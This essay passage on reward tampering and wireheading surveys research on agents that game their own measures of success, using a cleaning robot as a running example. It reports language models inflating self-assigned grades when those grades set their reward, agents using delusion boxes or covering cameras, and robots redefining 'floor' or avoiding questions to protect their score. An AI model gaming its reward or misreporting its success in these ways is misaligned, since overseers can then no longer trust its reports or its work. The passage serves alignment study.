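Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a general version of the closed-eyes result. "Wireheading" means tampering with the measurement of success instead of succeeding. In their model, the agent's reward depends only on its observations, while the designer cares about the hidden state. Suppose one action always produces an observation with the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most $r < 1$ per step. If the tampering action is always available, choosing it now yields at least $1-r$ more total reward than an honest step, however much the agent cares about the future. The proof is that an agent that always tampers gets the maximum reward at every step, so an honest step can only lower its total.

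They also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, film reviews and one-sentence news summaries. The models graded their own answers in both versions of the experiment, but their grades set the reward in only one. In the other, an external score set it. When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under external scoring. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right, so a model can do some of the task and also tamper with its reward.

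Self-assigned grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The second gap may not be entirely overconfidence, because Africa and Ting measured accuracy by how closely the wording matched a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The difference between the two gaps, 0.37, is a better estimate of the effect of controlling the reward. The experiment covers only small models and a very simple form of tampering, writing down a high number. The cleaning robot, by contrast, only has to leave its default unchanged and doesn't need to report anything false.

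An agent that has no control over its reward can still go wrong if it cannot always see that reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for such cases. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the agent might see its reward only after it presses a button, or only in areas with the right instruments. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers a reward that the agent never perceives but can estimate by an experiment, which may be costly. Opening a door is an experiment of this kind.

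Learning agents often explore by optimism: they assume that untried actions yield high rewards. Experience usually corrects this assumption when it is wrong, just as a blocked corridor corrects a robot's free-space assumption. But Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) point out in *Beyond Optimism* that when some rewards are unobservable, an optimistic agent can settle into poor behaviour and stop exploring. For example, a robot might assume that it gets top marks for mopping the attic, where no supervisor ever goes. It never receives a mark that would correct the assumption, so it may keep mopping there.

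### Computing the score from a world model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a different way to define what an agent maximises. He was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any it likes, and had argued that a reward-seeking agent would use it. Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then computes its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, from the states in that model. If $h$ is the agent's history, $q$ its model and $z$ a possible sequence of hidden states, the utility is

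$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

The expected number of clean floors has this form, where $z$ specifies which floors are clean and $u_q$ counts them. Hibbard compares it to how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of his sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness rather than what he can see.

In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables that follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance of a deviation at each step. The agent earns a point when its action matches one of these variables, which it can't observe but can infer from the two it can. It also has a delusion box that can override both observations. Hibbard proves that the agent leaves the box off, because otherwise it would lose track of the variable and match it less often.

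This agent keeps looking because its action has to fit the hidden state. If it earned a point whenever the variable was true, and could not affect it, looking would be worthless, just as looking without cleaning is for the robot. Hibbard notes that an agent also stops gaining from observation in a deterministic world once its model is accurate, because it can then predict everything. He argues from examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

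Hibbard's agent also keeps only the most probable model, which can bring back the problem with "floors believed clean". Suppose the robot gives probability 0.6 to a model in which unseen floors are always clean and 0.4 to one in which half of them are dirty. Averaging over both models gives each floor a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of being clean. If the robot keeps only the likelier model, it treats all eight floors as certainly clean and has no reason to open a door. Hibbard suggests that an agent should often keep some reward for learning after its training, which would give the robot a reason to look.

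An agent that computes utility from a model can still have an incentive to deceive itself if the designer picks the wrong part of the model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent has no such incentive if its utility depends only on a part of the state that self-deception leaves unchanged. But the image on a robot's camera is also part of the state, so a robot whose utility depended on that image would still cover its camera.

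### What "clean floors" refers to

A designer who wants to score real floors has to say which variable in the robot's model represents them. If the robot learns its model from experience, the designer must do this before knowing what variables the model will have. Hibbard suggests writing a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, and having the agent search its model for a match. He acknowledges that the search may find no match, or several.

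John Wentworth considers a harder version, in which an AI system has to serve a person whose world model differs from its own. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that what people value depends mostly on latent variables in their own models. They want the things they value to be true, not just to seem true. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. People can also value things they have never thought about. An owner who wants clean floors presumably wants the floor of an undiscovered thirteenth room to be clean too, although neither her world model nor the robot's includes that room.

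But a latent variable may correspond to nothing outside the model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, the AI system cannot make them happy. The system could adopt the person's model, but then its predictions may be wrong. It could instead use its own model, which may not include the things the person cares about.

Asking the person to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines someone who would hate a world with a hidden genocide but doesn't notice the genocide in the pictures. The system might conclude that people object to mass killings only when the killings appear in the news. Similarly, an owner who compares photographs of two buildings may choose the one with its doors shut, and so teach the robot to shut doors. If the system asks her to rank its possible actions instead, she has to predict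 their effects, and she may not be able to. The system also can't work out all her values by watching her, because her choices don't show how she values things they don't affect.

Wentworth thinks some latent variables correspond to something real. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, so "tree" refers to a pattern in the world. He proposes natural latents as a way to find such patterns, so that a goal can refer to them.

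### When the ontology changes

Even if the designer finds the right variable, the robot may later replace the model that contains it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls it an "ontological crisis" when an agent's goal no longer has a clear meaning in its new ontology.

A common example is an agent built to maximise the mass of diamond in the world. Suppose its first model treats atoms as indivisible, and its goal is to have as many carbon atoms as possible bonded to four others. It then learns a more accurate model, which has protons, neutrons and electrons but no variable for a carbon atom. If it applies the old goal unchanged, it finds nothing to count and gives every plan a score of zero. It could look for a replacement, such as a nucleus with six protons, but then it must decide whether the number of neutrons matters. A chemist would call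 all of these nuclei carbon, but the original goal was defined without reference to neutrons.

Most discoveries are less disruptive. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes an "ontic shift", in which an agent comes to believe that a particular thing exists, from an "ontological shift", in which it changes its mind about a whole class of things. Finding a thirteenth room is an ontic shift and leaves the category "floor" intact. According to the essay, a more capable system will probably keep everyday categories such as tables and chairs, once it has learned them properly, but replace the concepts of fundamental physics. If so, a goal about floors is safer than one about atoms, because the agent is more likely to keep the category the goal depends on.

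De Blanc's method translates the goal automatically. It builds a map $\phi$ from each state in the new ontology to a set of probabilities over states in the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function, the agent scores a new state with $U\circ\phi$, translating the state with $\phi$ and then applying $U$. The method chooses $\phi$ together with a map in the other direction, so that each model predicts as closely as possible how the other changes and what the agent will sense.

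In de Blanc's example, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. His program searched for a suitable map ten times from random starting points, and this was the best result:

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to |
|---|---|
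| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end keeps its score of 1 and every other cell scores 0, as most people would expect. This example is easy because the agent can recognise the end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand in cell 3 of the old corridor, the same map would give the new cell 4 a score of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. The agent would go to cell 4, and it is hard to say whether its designer would have wanted that.

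De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. It can also miss differences that the robot can't sense. Suppose a technician tells the robot that some clean-looking floors carry bacteria, which its sensors can't detect and which don't affect how the floor gets dirty. The method compares only what the robot can sense and how states change, so it can translate both kinds of clean-looking floor as "clean", even though a hospital would want the robot to treat them differently.

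### Is a pool bottom a floor?

A goal can become unclear without any change in the ontology, because it can be doubtful whether something belongs to a category. Suppose the robot comes across the bottom of a swimming pool and a steel grating above a boiler pit. People stand on the pool bottom, but it is usually under water. People walk on the grating, but most dirt falls through it. The robot has to decide whether its default applies to each of them and whether its goal covers them.

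The robot can find out by observation whether its default applies to gratings. The default of 0.8 came from solid floors in ordinary rooms, and dirt collects differently on a grating, so the robot should estimate a separate rate for gratings. If it inspects five and finds them all clean, a flat prior gives a probability of 6/7 ≈ 0.86 that the next one is clean. The robot may also apply one floor default to gratings and not another. For example, it might expect a grating to bear weight as other floors do, but not expect dirt to stay on it.

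The robot cannot learn from any number of inspections whether its owner wanted gratings cleaned. That depends on what she meant by "clean floors", and she may never have thought about gratings.

The robot's score can also bias what it counts as a floor. If it earns a point for each clean floor, it gains by counting more things as floors. Counting the pool bottom, with the usual 0.8 probability of being clean, raises its expected score by 0.8 without any work. If it loses a point for each dirty floor, it gains by deciding that a filthy grating is not a floor. The designer could prevent both by fixing the list of floors in advance, but the robot would then ignore the thirteenth room.

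### Remedies and objections

If the reward scores the expected state, as "expected number clean" does, the robot no longer gains by staying ignorant. Amodei and colleagues note that a reward based on actions and observations can in theory always match the true objective, but is often too complicated to use. For example, to track twelve floors whose states may be related, the robot might need a probability for each of the $2^{12}=4{,}096$ combinations of clean and dirty, and each additional floor doubles that number.

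A more basic objection is that the score is only as accurate as the agent's beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) defines reward as an average over the states the agent thinks possible, and analyses how errors in the agent's model affect its beliefs and, through them, the reward it learns. Suppose people shut the door on messy rooms, so only half of the unseen floors are clean. Cleaning subtracts 0.1 from the score, and a trip to the room subtracts 0.3. A robot that gives an unseen floor a 0.8 chance of being clean expects to gain 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 by looking and cleaning, which is less than the trip subtracts, so it stays where it is. The true average gain is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which would justify the trip, but the robot never discovers its mistake because it never goes.

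A designer can also reward the robot for looking. If the robot is scored on floors believed clean and trips carry no penalty, any reward above 0.2$c$ per room is enough. Once it finds dirt, it will clean the floor, since the point it regains outweighs the penalty for cleaning. *RLAF* (2025) describes a score that combines goals the agent has seen itself achieve, expected progress on those it can't see, and a reward for reducing uncertainty.

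Rewarding the robot for each bit of uncertainty it removes can misdirect it, because the most uncertain floor may not be the most important. A floor with a 0.8 probability of being clean has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A busy lobby that is equally likely to be clean or dirty has 1 bit, and it becomes uncertain again soon after each visit. If the reward per bit is high enough, the robot will keep going back to the lobby instead of cleaning. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent instead values information for the better choices it allows later. This rules out pointless trips, but it can't help a robot scored on the floors it believes are clean, because finding dirt never improves its score.

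Another option is to penalise the robot for wrongly announcing that it has finished, as *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (2026) proposes. If a correct announcement earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the robot should announce that all the floors are clean only when it is more than 90% sure. With eight independent unseen floors, the probability that all are clean is 0.17, so the robot has to look first. But the proposal uses the agent's own internal model to determine whether the goal has been met. If that model lists unseen floors as clean by default, the robot can announce success at once and escape the penalty.

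When the robot is unsure whether something belongs to a category, it can ask its owner. Suppose the pool bottom is dirty and the robot thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she counts it as a floor. Cleaning it earns 1 point if she does, and subtracts 0.3 points either way. If the robot cleans it without asking, it gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points on average. If it asks first and cleans only after a "yes", it gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35 points on average, before subtracting anything for the question. The answer is therefore worth 0.15 points, and the robot should ask if the question subtracts less than that.

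Because people can't answer such questions all day, Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn when a quicker check is a good substitute for a detailed human evaluation. It might begin by asking whether a room is clean, and later rely mostly on looking for visible dirt. This works for the state of a floor, where the robot can compare the two checks. It is less useful for deciding what counts as a floor, because the owner's answer may depend on how the robot asks. For example, she might agree that the bottom of a pool is a floor but still not want the robot to drain the pool.

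The robot also chooses what to ask about. If it loses a point for each dirty floor, and surfaces it hasn't asked about don't count, then asking whether a filthy grating is a floor can only hurt its score. It must clean the grating or lose a point if the answer is yes, and its score stays the same if the answer is no.
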